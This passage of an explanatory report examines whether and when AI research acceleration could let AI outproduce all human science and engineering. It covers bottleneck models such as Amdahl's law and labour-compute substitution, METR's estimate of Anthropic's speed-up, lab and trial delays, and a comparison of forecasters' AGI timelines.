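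If a company's staff became 1.7 times as productive, its overall progress would speed up by much less, because progress also depends on compute for training and experiments. The table starts with overall progress and calculates the labour behind it. It assumes that training compute grew fourfold a year before the acceleration and still does, that algorithms became three times as efficient each year before the acceleration, and that labour and experiments matter equally.

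| Overall progress | Progress in algorithms | Research labour |
|---|---|---|
| 1.13 times as fast | 1.3 times as fast | 1.7 times as much |
| 1.3 times as fast | 1.7 times as fast | 2.8 times as much |
| 1.7 times as fast | 2.6 times as fast | 6.7 times as much |
| 2 times as fast | 3.3 times as fast | 11 times as much |

So if AI made every employee 1.7 times as productive and changed nothing else, progress would be only 13% faster. To make progress 1.7 times as fast, AI would have to effectively multiply research labour nearly sevenfold. The true multiple should be higher, because the table leaves out the growing difficulty of finding new ideas.

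Anthropic's staff informally report that the company's internal models make them about 12 times as productive, according to Cotra, who finds this surprisingly close to her own estimate of ten. The agreement is encouraging but not very strong evidence, since her estimate could easily be off by a factor of two and people often misjudge how much AI helps them. A 2025 METR experiment found that AI made experienced programmers less productive.

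A tenfold gain in labour would not by itself meet the condition for self-sustaining acceleration. dprkay reads METR's chart as showing a gain of 29 points a year. If the tenfold gain had all happened within a year at that rate, each point would have raised labour by about 8% and total research effort by about 4%. The real increases per point are probably lower, because some of the gain came earlier and some came from running more AI rather than better AI. The AECI and ECI scales may differ slightly, and a different estimate of the return to research would change the threshold. But on the numbers Cunningham and colleagues chose, Anthropic could be progressing twice as fast and still be well short of the threshold.

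### Whether researchers can make up for scarce chips

These conversions assume that labour and experiments matter equally, and that ten times the labour helps a good deal even without more chips. A company that automated its research could increase its labour enormously within months, but would have to wait for factories to make more chips. Experiments already take up most of the compute used to develop models. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only 10% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to final training runs.

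The formula that economists use to combine human and AI work can also combine research labour (L) with compute for experiments (E):

research effort = (½L^ω + ½E^ω)^(1/ω)

A lower ω means that labour and compute for experiments are poorer replacements for each other. The table shows how much research effort grows when labour increases but compute does not.

| Research labour | ω = 0 | ω = −½ | ω = −1 | No substitution |
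|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times as much | 3.2 | 2.3 | 1.8 | 1 |
| 100 times as much | 10 | 3.3 | 2.0 | 1 |
| Unlimited | unlimited | 4 | 2 | 1 |

In the last column, extra researchers achieve nothing because they have no chips to test their ideas on. Davidson says METR's finding rules out strong views of this kind, which he has seen economists endorse. Anthropic's progress roughly doubled even though its compute had not started growing faster. If algorithms at Anthropic are improving 2.6 times as fast, ω = −1 looks wrong too, since under that value no amount of labour could more than double the effort. At the low end of METR's range, though, algorithms would be improving only about 1.5 times as fast, which ω = −1 allows.

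The finding doesn't distinguish between the first two columns, which matter most for the future. In one, ten times the labour raises research effort to 3.2 times its old level, and effort keeps rising without limit as labour grows. In the other, the same increase raises effort to 2.3 times its old level, and effort never exceeds four times that level however much labour is added. Davidson likewise thinks the most plausible bottlenecks were always the ones that appear a bit later. METR saw no obvious obstacle to further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted its analysis of the bottlenecks.

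Direct attempts to measure how well labour replaces compute haven't helped much. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu looked at how AI companies responded as the relative prices of the two changed, and their results were inconclusive. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute, which would be expensive, though less so with AI agents in place of the human researchers. Their cheapest suggestion is to ask managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or twice as much of both. The managers would be guessing, but they choose between researchers and compute every day.

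Labour might also fail to replace the compute used in the training runs themselves. Cunningham and colleagues discuss evidence from Hans Gundlach and others that algorithms for the first stage of training have improved by about 2.5 times a year at the largest scales but only 1.5 times at small ones. This means some new methods help much more in very large models. An automated workforce that found such methods faster would have to wait for enough chips to use them. However, researchers may have found methods that suit large models because they expected to train them. If chips became the limit, people and AI would have more reason to look for methods that don't need more chips.

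The supply of chips also depends on money. Better AI earns more revenue, which pays for more chips, which allow better AI. This second feedback makes the condition for self-sustaining acceleration easier to meet, although AI companies have so far funded much of their growth with investors' money instead of revenue. Cunningham and colleagues expect this route to be slower because chips take much longer to make and install than a better algorithm takes to copy.

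In a July 2026 note for METR (2026) about the paper, Whitfill and Tom Cunningham list shortages of data, training compute and experiments among the reasons an acceleration might not last. They don't find the evidence for any of these reasons overwhelming, and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. Davidson, writing after the Anthropic assessment, thinks whether progress will accelerate on its own "could go either way". Even if it doesn't, he expects full automation of AI research to make progress two or three times as fast.

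### Google DeepMind's steadier pace

Google DeepMind seems to have had a different experience in 2026. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) describes an October report in which the company found no significant speed-up in its own AI progress. AI was writing most of its production code, but a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. Its Gemini 4 Argon model scored above the trend, which Google DeepMind attributed to more compute and greater investment of its own.

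Seven weeks later the company's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, sounded more impressed in an interview published on 29 November, which Faisal (2026) summarises in *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself*. He called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the quality of the Gemini 4 models and the speed of their release. By this he meant AI helping people to design models, tune settings, produce training data and fix mistakes, and he didn't claim that the process ran by itself. Google had released four of the models between 13 October and 18 November.

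The two statements conflict less than they seem to. Whitfill and Cunningham point out that some people use "recursive self-improvement" for any feedback from AI to better AI, while others reserve it for growth that keeps accelerating, or for research without people. Kavukcuoglu's use is close to the first and loosest sense. Naam's point about diminishing returns also applies, since AI can be a major factor in just keeping progress from slowing. Four releases in five weeks are also weak evidence about the pace of research, because a company can make several versions of a model from the same underlying advance.

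Google DeepMind's results are harder to reconcile with Anthropic's. Anthropic may be using more capable agents, or using them more, and Google DeepMind's index may not measure the same abilities as AECI. METR got a lower figure, 1.4, from all developers' models, as expected if Anthropic had sped up more than its competitors. Whatever the reason, a factor of two at one company may not hold across the industry. Google DeepMind also reported its own results, and no outside team examined its records as METR did at Anthropic.

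### Eight times as much code

Companies can count code much more easily than they can measure research. Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026, its engineers each merged about eight times as much code per day as before AI agents. Merged code has been added to the shared version of a program, so the figure excludes unused drafts. It still overstates the gain in productivity, for several reasons.

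Counting lines of code can overstate how much AI speeds up research. AI often uses more lines than a person to do the same thing, and the extra code is probably worth less per line. Programming is also only part of a researcher's job, which includes deciding what to test and interpreting the results. METR (2026) surveyed technical workers in May about both the speed and the value of their work with AI, because people who can finish tasks faster also take on tasks they would once have skipped as unimportant. Respondents estimated their gains at between 1.4 and 2 times.

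The value of work can grow much more slowly than the amount. For example, if an engineer does her most useful programming task first, and the second is half as useful, the third a third as useful, and so on, then eight tasks are worth 2.7 times as much as one. If programming made up half the value of her job and the rest stayed the same, the total value of her work would rise by a factor of 1.9.

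Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, thinks the code figure is still evidence of a large gain. He assumes that each line is as good and as concise as lines written before 2025, and finds that coding agents alone have more than doubled the output of Anthropic's researchers under every standard economic model he tried. Others at METR disagree, and his result depends heavily on that assumption. If half of the new lines are padding, useful code has increased fourfold, not eightfold, and discounting code written for unimportant tasks would lower the figure further.

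Code that passes a test may not be good enough to use. METR's *Notes* describes a study in which software maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI-written changes that passed automatic tests. Anthropic's count mostly avoids this problem because it includes only merged code. But a company that counted every program its agents wrote, or every test they passed, would exaggerate AI's contribution much more than Anthropic did.

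### From faster AI research to faster science

METR's finding covers one kind of research at one company, and models' performance on well-specified tasks. Lorica notes that it is therefore unclear how well the result applies to more complex work. For AI to outperform all human science and engineering combined through AI research, the improvements have to carry over to chemistry, medicine and engineering.

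The feedback condition includes only the abilities that help AI improve algorithms, so AI research could accelerate for years while AI got better at biology no faster than before. Cunningham and colleagues think such a narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term than a broad one, partly because other fields may lack the data that models need to learn from.

How much AI progress carries over to other fields matters as much as how fast it happens. If AI companies made ten years of progress in one, and a fifth of it helped with biology, biologists would get two years' worth of improvement in their models that year. That would be a big improvement for one year, but far less than people might expect if they heard that AI progress had become ten times as fast.

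The share that carries over could also rise suddenly. An AI that was good only at improving algorithms might discover a way for models to learn from far fewer examples, or to keep learning while people use them. Cunningham and colleagues think a discovery like this could quickly turn narrow progress into broad progress, because a model that could learn from a few dozen experiments would need much less data from each new field. Nobody knows how hard such a method is to find. It may also be the kind of idea AI agents are worst at, because its value would show only after a long, expensive test on a large model.

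## Experiments, trials and construction as limits on the pace

AI researchers may wait weeks for a large model to finish training. A toxicologist may wait two years to learn whether a chemical gives rats cancer, and faster thinking doesn't shorten that wait. Computer engineers use a formula called Amdahl's law to work out how much the slow part of a process holds back the whole. If AI does a share f of a research project s times as fast, and the rest takes as long as before, then

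speed-up of the whole project = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

Suppose AI does 80% of the work ten times as fast. That part now takes 8% of the original time and the rest still takes 20%, so the project finishes in 28% of the time, or about 3.6 times as fast. If AI did 90% of the work instantly, the remaining 10% would still limit the project to ten times its original speed.

| Share of the work AI speeds up | 10 times as fast | 100 times as fast | Instantly |
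|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.05 | 1.05 | 1.05 |
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 80% | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

*Why AI will not speed up science (yet)* gives an example from biology in which reading the literature and thinking of hypotheses take 5% of a project's time. Doing them 100 times as fast would shorten the project by less than 5%. The 5% is illustrative rather than measured, and an AI that also designed the experiments and analysed the results would speed up a larger share of the project.

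Amdahl's law limits how much faster a single project can go, but the aggregate threshold depends on how much progress arrives each year. Suppose a project takes ten years, eight of them in the laboratory. If AI did all the thinking instantly, the project would still take eight years, so it would be only 1.25 times as fast. But if AI planned ten times as many projects as people could, and laboratories had room for them all, ten times as many results would arrive each year after the first eight years. A shortage of laboratories, patients or money would limit AI's yearly output, while long experiments would only delay it.

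Slow experiments hold people back too. When AI working alone is compared with human researchers, both sides have to wait for lab mice to grow. If they have equally good laboratories and technicians, AI could win just by choosing better experiments. Bottlenecks matter more when total output with AI is compared with total output without it, because AI may be unable to double that output if the laboratories are already full.

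### Weak links

Economists make a similar argument about tasks that depend on one another. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Aghion, Jones and Jones, 2019) builds on William Baumol's "cost disease". As farming and manufacturing became much more productive, their share of the economy shrank, which made growth depend more on services that improve slowly. The paper suggests that AI's effect on growth may likewise depend on the essential tasks that are hardest to improve.

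In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, the economist Benjamin Jones (2025) applies this to research. His model averages the output of a project's tasks, and a number θ sets how much the weak ones count, as ω does in the formula for research labour and computing power. Suppose two equally important tasks each have an output of 1, and AI raises one of them to a million. With θ = 1, the average is about 500,000. With θ = −1, which corresponds to Amdahl's law, it is just under 2.

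Wages make up about two-thirds of R&D spending, and equipment, materials and buildings make up the rest. Jones calculates that if everything in that remaining third became infinitely productive, research would go 2.25 times as fast at θ = −1. Amdahl's law accounts for a factor of 1.5, and spending the money saved on the tasks that are still slow accounts for another factor of 1.5. Bottlenecks are therefore less severe where money can buy more of the slow step, such as extra technicians or mice, but more spending can't shorten the time a mouse takes to age.

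AI has a much larger effect if it also takes over people's work. The table assumes that AI is infinitely good at whatever it does. Jones gives four of the figures, and the others follow from his formula.

| Share of researchers' tasks AI takes over | All equipment and materials improve without limit | Half of them don't improve |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.25 times as fast | 1.44 |
| 25% | 4 | 2.25 |
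| 50% | 9 | 4 |
| 90% | 225 | 18 |
| All | unlimited | 36 |

Equipment makes little difference while people still do most of the work, but becomes the main limit once AI does nearly all of it. Jones therefore expects enormous gains in pure mathematics and software, where almost all the work is thinking, and perhaps modest ones in drug development and particle physics.

The results depend heavily on θ. An earlier study by Jones and Mohammad Ahmadpoor estimated it for hundreds of fields and found negative values in all of them, with a median near −1. That study compared people within research teams, though, and a weak team member may not hold back a project in the same way as a slow machine. Jones also points out that his computer takes a minute to do a calculation that would take him a lifetime by hand, yet economics hasn't advanced at anything like that rate. This is good evidence that speeding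 up one task achieves little, but weaker evidence about the effect of AI that could take over most of the tasks.

Charles Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, extend the argument to the whole economy. Software makes up about 2% of American output, and they calculate that making it infinitely productive would raise output by only about 2%. They also estimate that 87% of the growth in American business productivity between 1950 and 2023 would have disappeared if machines had taken over no new tasks after 1950, which implies that most of the benefit came from machines taking on new tasks rather than getting better at the ones they already did.

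If AI continues the historical pattern, their model puts incomes in 2060 only 13% above the present trend. If machines throughout the economy improve as fast as computers have, growth becomes explosive by about 2060, unless people must always do some essential tasks. These numbers are preliminary. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) expects growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, mainly because its author thinks automation will happen sooner. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes another model in which growth can become explosive despite bottlenecks if machines take over tasks quickly enough. So part of the disagreement is about how soon AI can do the remaining tasks.

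Slow economic growth wouldn't show that AI was still short of the threshold. AI could be making most of the world's discoveries while incomes rose by 2.5% a year, if the discoveries took decades to change what people produced.

### How long the slow steps take

| Step | Typical or actual time |
|---|---|
| Growing cells or waiting for a slow chemical reaction | days to weeks |
| Getting ethics, biosafety and data approvals | many months |
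| Breeding mice with the right genes | many months |
| Getting a research grant | 12–18 months |
| Standard cancer study in rats | about 2 years |
| Phase 3 drug trial, the last before approval | 1–4 years |
| TSMC's first chip factory in Arizona | about 3½ years, from 2021 to late 2024 |
| Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator | 15 years from approval to first collisions |

The figures for grants, mice and approvals come from *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)*, which adds that some mouse studies of disease give no useful result until the animals are old. Recruiting patients can take years, especially if their condition is rare.

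Nature sets only some of these times. Suppose a five-year project includes 15 months of waiting for a grant. A funder that decided in one month would make the project 1.3 times as fast without any AI, a far bigger gain than speeding up 5% of the work would give. The number of results per year wouldn't rise as much, because scientists work on other things while they wait. A company that pays for its own research can skip the grant application, but it still has to wait for its mice to age.

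### Amodei's forecast for biology

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, accepts that experiments limit what AI can do. He still predicted, in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), that biology and medicine would make 50 to 100 years of progress in the five to ten years after "powerful AI" arrives. By this he means a model that is smarter than a Nobel prizewinner in most fields, can direct laboratory work, and runs as millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed.

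Amodei thinks that major new tools and techniques, such as the gene-editing method CRISPR, account for more than half of biology's progress, though only about one appears each year. The same few people often make these discoveries, which suggests to him that skill matters more than long experiments. Some could have come much sooner. Biologists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise that they could use it to edit genes. Amodei guesses that AI could make such discoveries at least ten times as often, many of them at the same time.

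Even then, biology as a whole might not go ten times as fast. If these discoveries account for half of its progress and come ten times as fast, while the other half continues at the old pace, biology would progress 5.5 times as fast overall. That is 55 years of progress in ten, just inside his range. If every advance needs equal amounts of both kinds of work, Amdahl's law gives a speed-up of only 1.8 times.

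Amodei expects most other progress to follow from the major discoveries, but that progress can take many years. Researchers showed in 2012 that they could program CRISPR to cut chosen stretches of DNA, and British regulators approved the first CRISPR-based treatment in November 2023.

Amodei's own list of limits covers much of the same ground:

- **The speed of the outside world.** Cells, animals and machines work at their own pace, and some experiments have to wait for the results of others.
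- **Missing data.** Even superintelligent physicists might do little better than today's without more data from particle accelerators.
- **Complexity.** Nobody can predict a chaotic system very far ahead, however clever they are.
- **People.** Laws, habits and governments change slowly, and some experiments would harm the people who took part.
- **Physical laws.** For example, engineers can fit only so many transistors on a chip before it becomes unreliable.

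Amodei expects AI to find ways around many of these limits over time, but he is very sceptical that it could deliver a century of progress in a single year. Marginal Revolution's *Dario Amodei on AI and the optimistic scenario* (2024) considers laws and institutions tighter limits than he does. *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace* makes the opposite objection, that he gives no reason for AI to stop improving near the level of the best humans. He answers that it probably won't stop, but that extra intelligence will help less and less as other things become the limit.

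Two years later, the forecast is hard to judge because its five to ten years may not have begun. Amodei thought powerful AI could arrive as early as 2026, and he repeated his definition of it in a later essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*. AI now meets one part of that definition, since it can prove famous unsolved theorems. But it probably doesn't yet match a Nobel prizewinner in biology. When Reilly and colleagues gave the best agents real laboratory records, the agents rarely chose the right next experiment.

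In 2026 *Nature* published papers on two AI systems that suggest hypotheses in biology: Google DeepMind's Co-Scientist and Robin, from the non-profit laboratory FutureHouse. Both do in hours the reading and analysis that would normally take a team weeks or months, according to *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)*. Robin identified a possible treatment for dry macular degeneration, a leading cause of blindness, but the treatment still has to go through trials that take as long as they did before.

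### Obstacles to better AI

Amodei's timeline begins once powerful AI exists. Genewein and colleagues consider what might slow AI's own development toward superintelligence, and what might counter each obstacle.

| Possible obstacle | What might counter it |
|---|---|
| Too little good training data | artificial data, simulations and data that AI gathers as it works |
| Too little money, energy or hardware | revenue from AI, greater efficiency and more construction |
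| Neural networks reach their limits | new designs, which AI may help to find |
| AI research gets harder | AI that needs fewer experiments and less computing power |
| AI can't form new concepts from raw data | learning through experiment, or large groups of AIs |
| Nobody can test superhuman AI well enough | AI that helps to write and run the tests |
| Governments or companies deliberately slow AI down | commercial and international competition |

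They don't know which of these would only slow AI down and which could stop its progress for years. Difficulty forming new concepts could matter most for laboratory science. They think a modern model trained only on writing from before Newton would be highly unlikely to work out general relativity, a test close to the one Patel suggested. Even an AI that could invent new concepts would have to check them against the physical world, and could do so only as fast as chemical reactions and heavy machinery allow.

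The paper treats the growing difficulty of research as a smaller concern. It argues that a company might match the 18-fold increase in chip researchers since the 1970s within hours or weeks by running more copies of an AI, but that this would help only with the thinking, because the AI researchers would still have to run experiments and collect data.

### Ways around the slow steps

AI could get more out of slow experiments by choosing them better. In *AI in Science*, Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026) describe research productivity as the product of four numbers that measure how well a team generates questions, ideas and designs, and how well it tests them. Because the numbers multiply, better designs raise output even if testing is no faster. Suppose one drug in ten succeeds in trials. An AI that picked only drugs that would succeed would get ten times as many successful drugs from the same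 number of trials. Any further gain would require more trials, because every trial would already be succeeding. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl think experiments and clinical trials may hold back overall productivity for a long time, and they expect human judgement to remain important.

It is easy to test whether AI chooses drugs well. A comment on *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)* suggests including a few of the AI's lower-ranked candidates in the same experiment as its top-ranked ones. If the top-ranked candidates don't succeed more often, the ranking has added nothing. Practical limits can also change an experiment before it starts. The commenter notes that the laboratory testing suggestions from Robin, an AI system, used different cells from the ones Robin had proposed because they were quicker to get.

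Running experiments in parallel saves time, but it quickly becomes expensive when the experiments depend on one another. Suppose a project needs three rounds of mouse studies, each with ten options, and each study costs $5,000 and takes three months. Running the rounds in order takes 30 studies, $150,000 and nine months. Trying every combination at once takes only three months but requires 1,000 studies and $5 million. With five rounds, trying every combination would cost $500 million. A rich company might pay that for one important drug, but nobody could afford to do it for all of biology.

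Simulation could replace some experiments. It works best where scientists know the rules or have plenty of data, as they did for protein structures when Google DeepMind built AlphaFold. They have no comparably complete record of what new drugs do inside a living person. Genewein and colleagues doubt that anyone can simulate new organisms or the weather precisely for long periods. Benjamin Jones says that AlphaFold, despite its success, hasn't by itself sped up drug design very much. Researchers also have to check simulations against real experiments, so they would probably still need some experiments, though fewer than now.

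Robotic laboratories can shorten the wait between steps. Capable, a San Francisco start-up, announced in 2026 that it could go from an AI-led drug design to experimental data in 24 hours. Only one of the six parts of its system designs drugs with AI. The others include rapid chemical synthesis, quality control, and tests on cells and mice. To save time, the company built its own animal facility, got its procedures approved in advance and kept veterinarians on standby. It was still hiring engineers to connect its robots.

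If each round of testing took a day instead of a month, ten rounds would take ten days instead of ten months. But a 24-hour test can't show how a drug affects an animal as it ages. Capable's announcement is about speed and doesn't show that the company finds more drugs that work. The A-Lab in Berkeley was fast too, but outside chemists concluded that none of its compounds were new.

Clinical trials might speed up if drugs worked better. Amodei argues that many trials are slow because most new drugs barely work. A trial of a cancer drug that extends life by a few months needs many patients to distinguish the benefit from chance. The number of patients needed falls with the square of the effect, so a drug with ten times the effect needs about a hundredth as many. Amodei's best example is the mRNA vaccines against COVID-19, which regulators approved in nine months.

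However, a more effective drug doesn't make rare side effects easier to find. A trial needs about 3,000 patients to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case of a side effect that affects one patient in 1,000. The vaccine trials were quick partly because so many people were catching the disease. Researchers testing a drug to prevent Alzheimer's would have to wait years to see who became ill, unless they had an early sign that reliably predicted the disease. Amodei makes the same point about drugs against ageing.

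### Designs that people have to build

An engineering design counts as progress only once someone has built it and it works. That can take minutes for software but takes years for a chip factory, so if AI had started designing better factories in December 2026, the first would probably have opened in 2030. Human engineers face the same delay, but it matters more for AI because its abilities are changing so fast. The factories that open in any year reflect how good AI was when construction began, so AI might pass human engineers at design several years before its completed work exceeded theirs.

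The amount people can build is a harder limit. Doubling the number of bridge designs won't double the number of bridges if the supply of construction workers and steel stays the same. AI could still increase the number built by designing bridges that need less of both. Engineers understand steel and concrete much better than doctors understand the human body, so simulation should replace more tests in engineering than in medicine.

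Builders have less room for error than mathematicians, who lose almost nothing when a proof fails. Benjamin Jones notes that in much research and engineering, failure at one critical step ruins the whole project. If a machine has 1,000 essential parts, and each has a 99.9% chance of working, the machine has only a 37% chance of working. At 99.99% per part, its chance rises to 90%. An AI that made slightly fewer mistakes than people could therefore be far more useful on complicated machines, while one that worked quickly but made slightly more mistakes could waste years of construction. In practice, engineers test parts separately and add spares, which makes both effects smaller.

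AI could remove the shortage of builders if it could also run construction robots. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) examines when people would keep physical jobs in an economy with very capable AI. If computing power is finite, people may keep some tasks because automating them costs too much. If computing power grows without limit, people keep tasks permanently only if no amount of it could automate some essential task. The paper assumes that some physical tasks are essential, but that does not mean any of them is impossible to automate. It is hard to name a construction task that could never be automated, but construction may still take a long time to automate. Jones and Tonetti expect people to keep rewiring renovated buildings for at least several decades.

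## What forecasters expect, and which threshold they are dating

No major forecast gives a date for when AI will produce more science and engineering than all humans combined. Forecasters date other events, such as the automation of AI research or of office work. Mowshowitz lists six things that a "timeline" might measure, including the time until AI has particular abilities, until it has some effect on the physical world, and until people can no longer change the outcome. None of the six compares AI's research output with humanity's, so anyone who wants a date for AI surpassing that output has to infer it from a forecast of something else.

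### The AI Futures Project's dates

Some of the earliest dates come from Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project. On 10 November 2026, they forecast that a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR), which a company would choose over the world's best human AI researchers, will probably arrive in 2027. They also gave a 35–65% chance that Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI), which beats top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, will arrive before 2028. Both forecasts assume no substantial deliberate slowdown. For example, a 50% chance of TED-AI before 2028 on that assumption would fall to 40% overall if there were a 20% chance of a slowdown long enough to prevent it.

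METR's assessment of Anthropic influenced the group more than anything else. They inferred from it that AI had raised the pace of progress to 1.7 times its historical level, then estimated the date of SAR in six ways.

| Method | When SAR arrives |
|---|---|
| The group's earlier model, limited to simulations that match the 1.7 figure | February 2027 |
| Recent improvement in AI's research taste, continued in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
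| Growth in the research speed-up from each point of AI ability | July or December 2027 |
| Tom Davidson's simple model of self-improvement | some time in 2027 |
| Anthropic's chart of how much of its R&D is automated | late 2027 |
| Staff reports of how much AI speeds up their work | mid-2028 |

The group's earlier model simulates many possible futures, and the median date is February 2027 among those in which AI has sped up progress by 1.7 times by November 2026. The date gets later if the simulations must also match a speed-up of 1.2 times in May, because most simulations that reach 1.7 rise faster than that. The research-taste method is simpler and assumes no further acceleration. Davidson's model gives superintelligence in about a year, but only if better software can keep progress accelerating without more chips.

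These methods give fairly similar dates, but most use the same few months of data from one company. If Anthropic's staff overestimate how much AI helps them, or METR's estimate is too high, several of the dates will be too early.

The earlier model also did badly. Less than three months before, its most aggressive version, which used Daniel Kokotajlo's estimates, gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by at least 1.7 times in November. So either the model was wrong or the 1.7 figure is too high. The February date assumes the figure is correct and is based on the few simulations that happened to match it, perhaps for the wrong reasons. Lifland and colleagues could not determine why the model had failed. They published quickly and warned of possible errors, though they thought it very unlikely that any would undermine their main conclusions.

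The group's dates have moved a long way, both later and earlier. When Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI takes over AI research, they considered 2027 the most likely year for human-level AI, though their median dates were somewhat later. That December, the AI Futures Project released a new model that put full automation of coding three to five years later than its previous model had. The project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported that Kokotajlo's median for that milestone had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028.

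The group's August *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) shows how such a date depends on a few guesses. It defines an Automated Coder as AI that a company would keep even if that meant firing all its human software engineers. Kokotajlo guessed that AI was making engineers twice as fast, that the gain above normal speed was doubling every five months, and that an Automated Coder would correspond to engineers working 20 times as fast. The gain would then have to grow from 1 to 19, or a little over four doublings, which gives a date of about May 2028. Staff surveys at Anthropic suggested a doubling time of 3.6 months, which would move the date up to November 2027.

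### The step from SAR to TED-AI

In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) objects that METR's evidence concerns only AI research. People who think AI will lack data from other fields therefore have little new reason to expect a short gap between SAR and TED-AI.

A model by ronbodkin (2026), in *AI Takeoff*, shows how much this step can matter. It separates two kinds of research judgement: predicting which small experiments will still work at full scale, and telling whether a higher score means a better model in real use. AI can practise the first because the results come back, but the second is much harder to measure. In the model, TED-AI arrives in June 2027 if AI improves at both as fast as the AI Futures Project assumes, and in February 2029 if it improves at the second only a sixth as fast. The one-sixth figure is a guess, but nobody has measured the faster rate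 for the second kind of judgement either.

### What the expert panel expects

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) gives much later dates. It repeatedly surveys AI scientists, economists, people in industry, policy researchers, the general public and "superforecasters", who did exceptionally well in forecasting contests. The panel gave its latest dates for artificial general intelligence (AGI) between 20 April and 11 May 2026, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). LEAP defined AGI as AI on sale to the public that outperforms 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of their non-physical tasks, for at most five times the cost of human labour.

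The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists will agree before 2100 that such AI exists. If they do, the median date is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters gave a median date of 2047. After accounting for the 20% chance that experts gave to it not arriving this century, the chance by 2050 is about 40%, and it reaches 50% in about 2057. People often overlook this and quote 2050 as the date by which experts think AGI is as likely as not.

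The definitions cannot explain the gap between these dates and the AI Futures Project's. LEAP's AGI has to beat 90% of professionals, while TED-AI has to beat the top experts, so on skill alone LEAP's AGI should come first. LEAP also requires that the AGI be on sale and that most panellists agree it exists, which might add a few years, but not thirty. Some of the gap may arise because the survey closed before AI solved a Millennium Prize problem and before METR's assessment of Anthropic.

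LEAP has also asked about a "rapid" scenario, closer to the aggregate threshold, in which AI does years of research in days or weeks by 2030, among other feats. The survey asked experts what percentage of panellists would choose this scenario in 2030 as the best match for events, and the average answer was 23%. An expert could be almost certain that a quarter of the panel will choose the scenario and still think it won't happen. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* (2025) originally reported the figure as a 23% chance of the scenario happening, and the institute corrected the report after readers pointed out the mistake.

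### Researchers and open platforms

In 2023, Katja Grace led the latest large survey to ask AI researchers for dates, later published in a journal with Thomas, Stein-Perlman and colleagues (2025). It asked some researchers when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and their combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2047. It asked others when machines would be able to do every occupation, and their combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2116. An occupation is a collection of tasks, so the two dates should be close. A comment on *The case for AGI by 2030* cites only the 2116 date as evidence that experts are conservative, but the 2047 date would make them seem much less so.

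A newer survey, which Sandle (2026) describes in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, found that more than half of the AI researchers questioned want to slow or stop frontier AI development. That is an opinion about policy, and someone could hold it whether they expect SAR in 2027 or 2040.

Anyone can make a prediction on open forecasting platforms such as Metaculus. Its best-known question on general AI asks about a single system that can, among other things, pass a long conversation test and assemble a model car. A system could do all of that and add almost nothing to science. FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (2026) charts dates from Metaculus and 14 named forecasters for the automation of most cognitive labour, on a scale from 2026 to 2046. That event is closer to AI outperforming all human science and engineering,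 but cognitive labour includes far more than research, and research includes a lot of physical work.

Anthropic's prediction of "powerful AI" by early 2027 comes closer to dating when AI could outperform all human science and engineering combined, because Amodei's definition includes millions of fast copies, enough to work more hours than all the world's researchers. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* tries to make the prediction precise enough to test and judges it unlikely to come true.

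EconoTimes' *OpenAI Survey Finds 97.6% of Respondents Expect AI to Speed Discovery* (2026) describes a survey question much like the with-and-without comparison. It reports that 250 people imagined an important discovery in their field that would take ten years without AI. AI would double the pace if it cut that to five years, but the 97.6% also includes people who expected a much smaller speedup.

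### METR's pilot study

In August 2025, METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* reported a pilot study with the Forecasting Research Institute. Eight people with experience in AI research or AI forecasting and ten superforecasters estimated the probability that, in some two-year period before 2029, effective compute would grow by as large a factor as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024. This would require progress to be three times as fast.

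The median expert gave this acceleration a 20% chance and the median superforecaster 8%. METR then asked them to suppose that AI did better than human researchers on month-long open-ended projects. The superforecasters' median rose to 18%, while the experts' hardly changed, at 20.5%. The experts thought the acceleration more likely than not if an expert panel agreed that AI could replace human researchers, but some superforecasters remained far more sceptical. METR calls the results only suggestive because there were few participants and some of their answers differed by several orders of magnitude.

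A two-year period that ends before 2029 has to start by the beginning of 2027. METR later estimated that Anthropic's pace had roughly doubled, which makes the threefold acceleration look more likely than it did in 2025. But one company's pace would still soon have to rise much further.

The two groups disagreed much more about the consequences. For each of four extreme events, including a halving or doubling of world energy use within a year, the superforecasters' median probability was below 0.5% and the experts' was above 18%. The gap did not close even when both groups assumed that AI progress would be three or ten times as fast. Many experts thought a threefold acceleration implied AGI, which they expected to change the world enormously, while superforecasters pointed to technical and physical barriers. People who agree about how soon AI research will speed up may therefore still disagree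 about when AI will outproduce the world's engineers.

### How earlier forecasts have done

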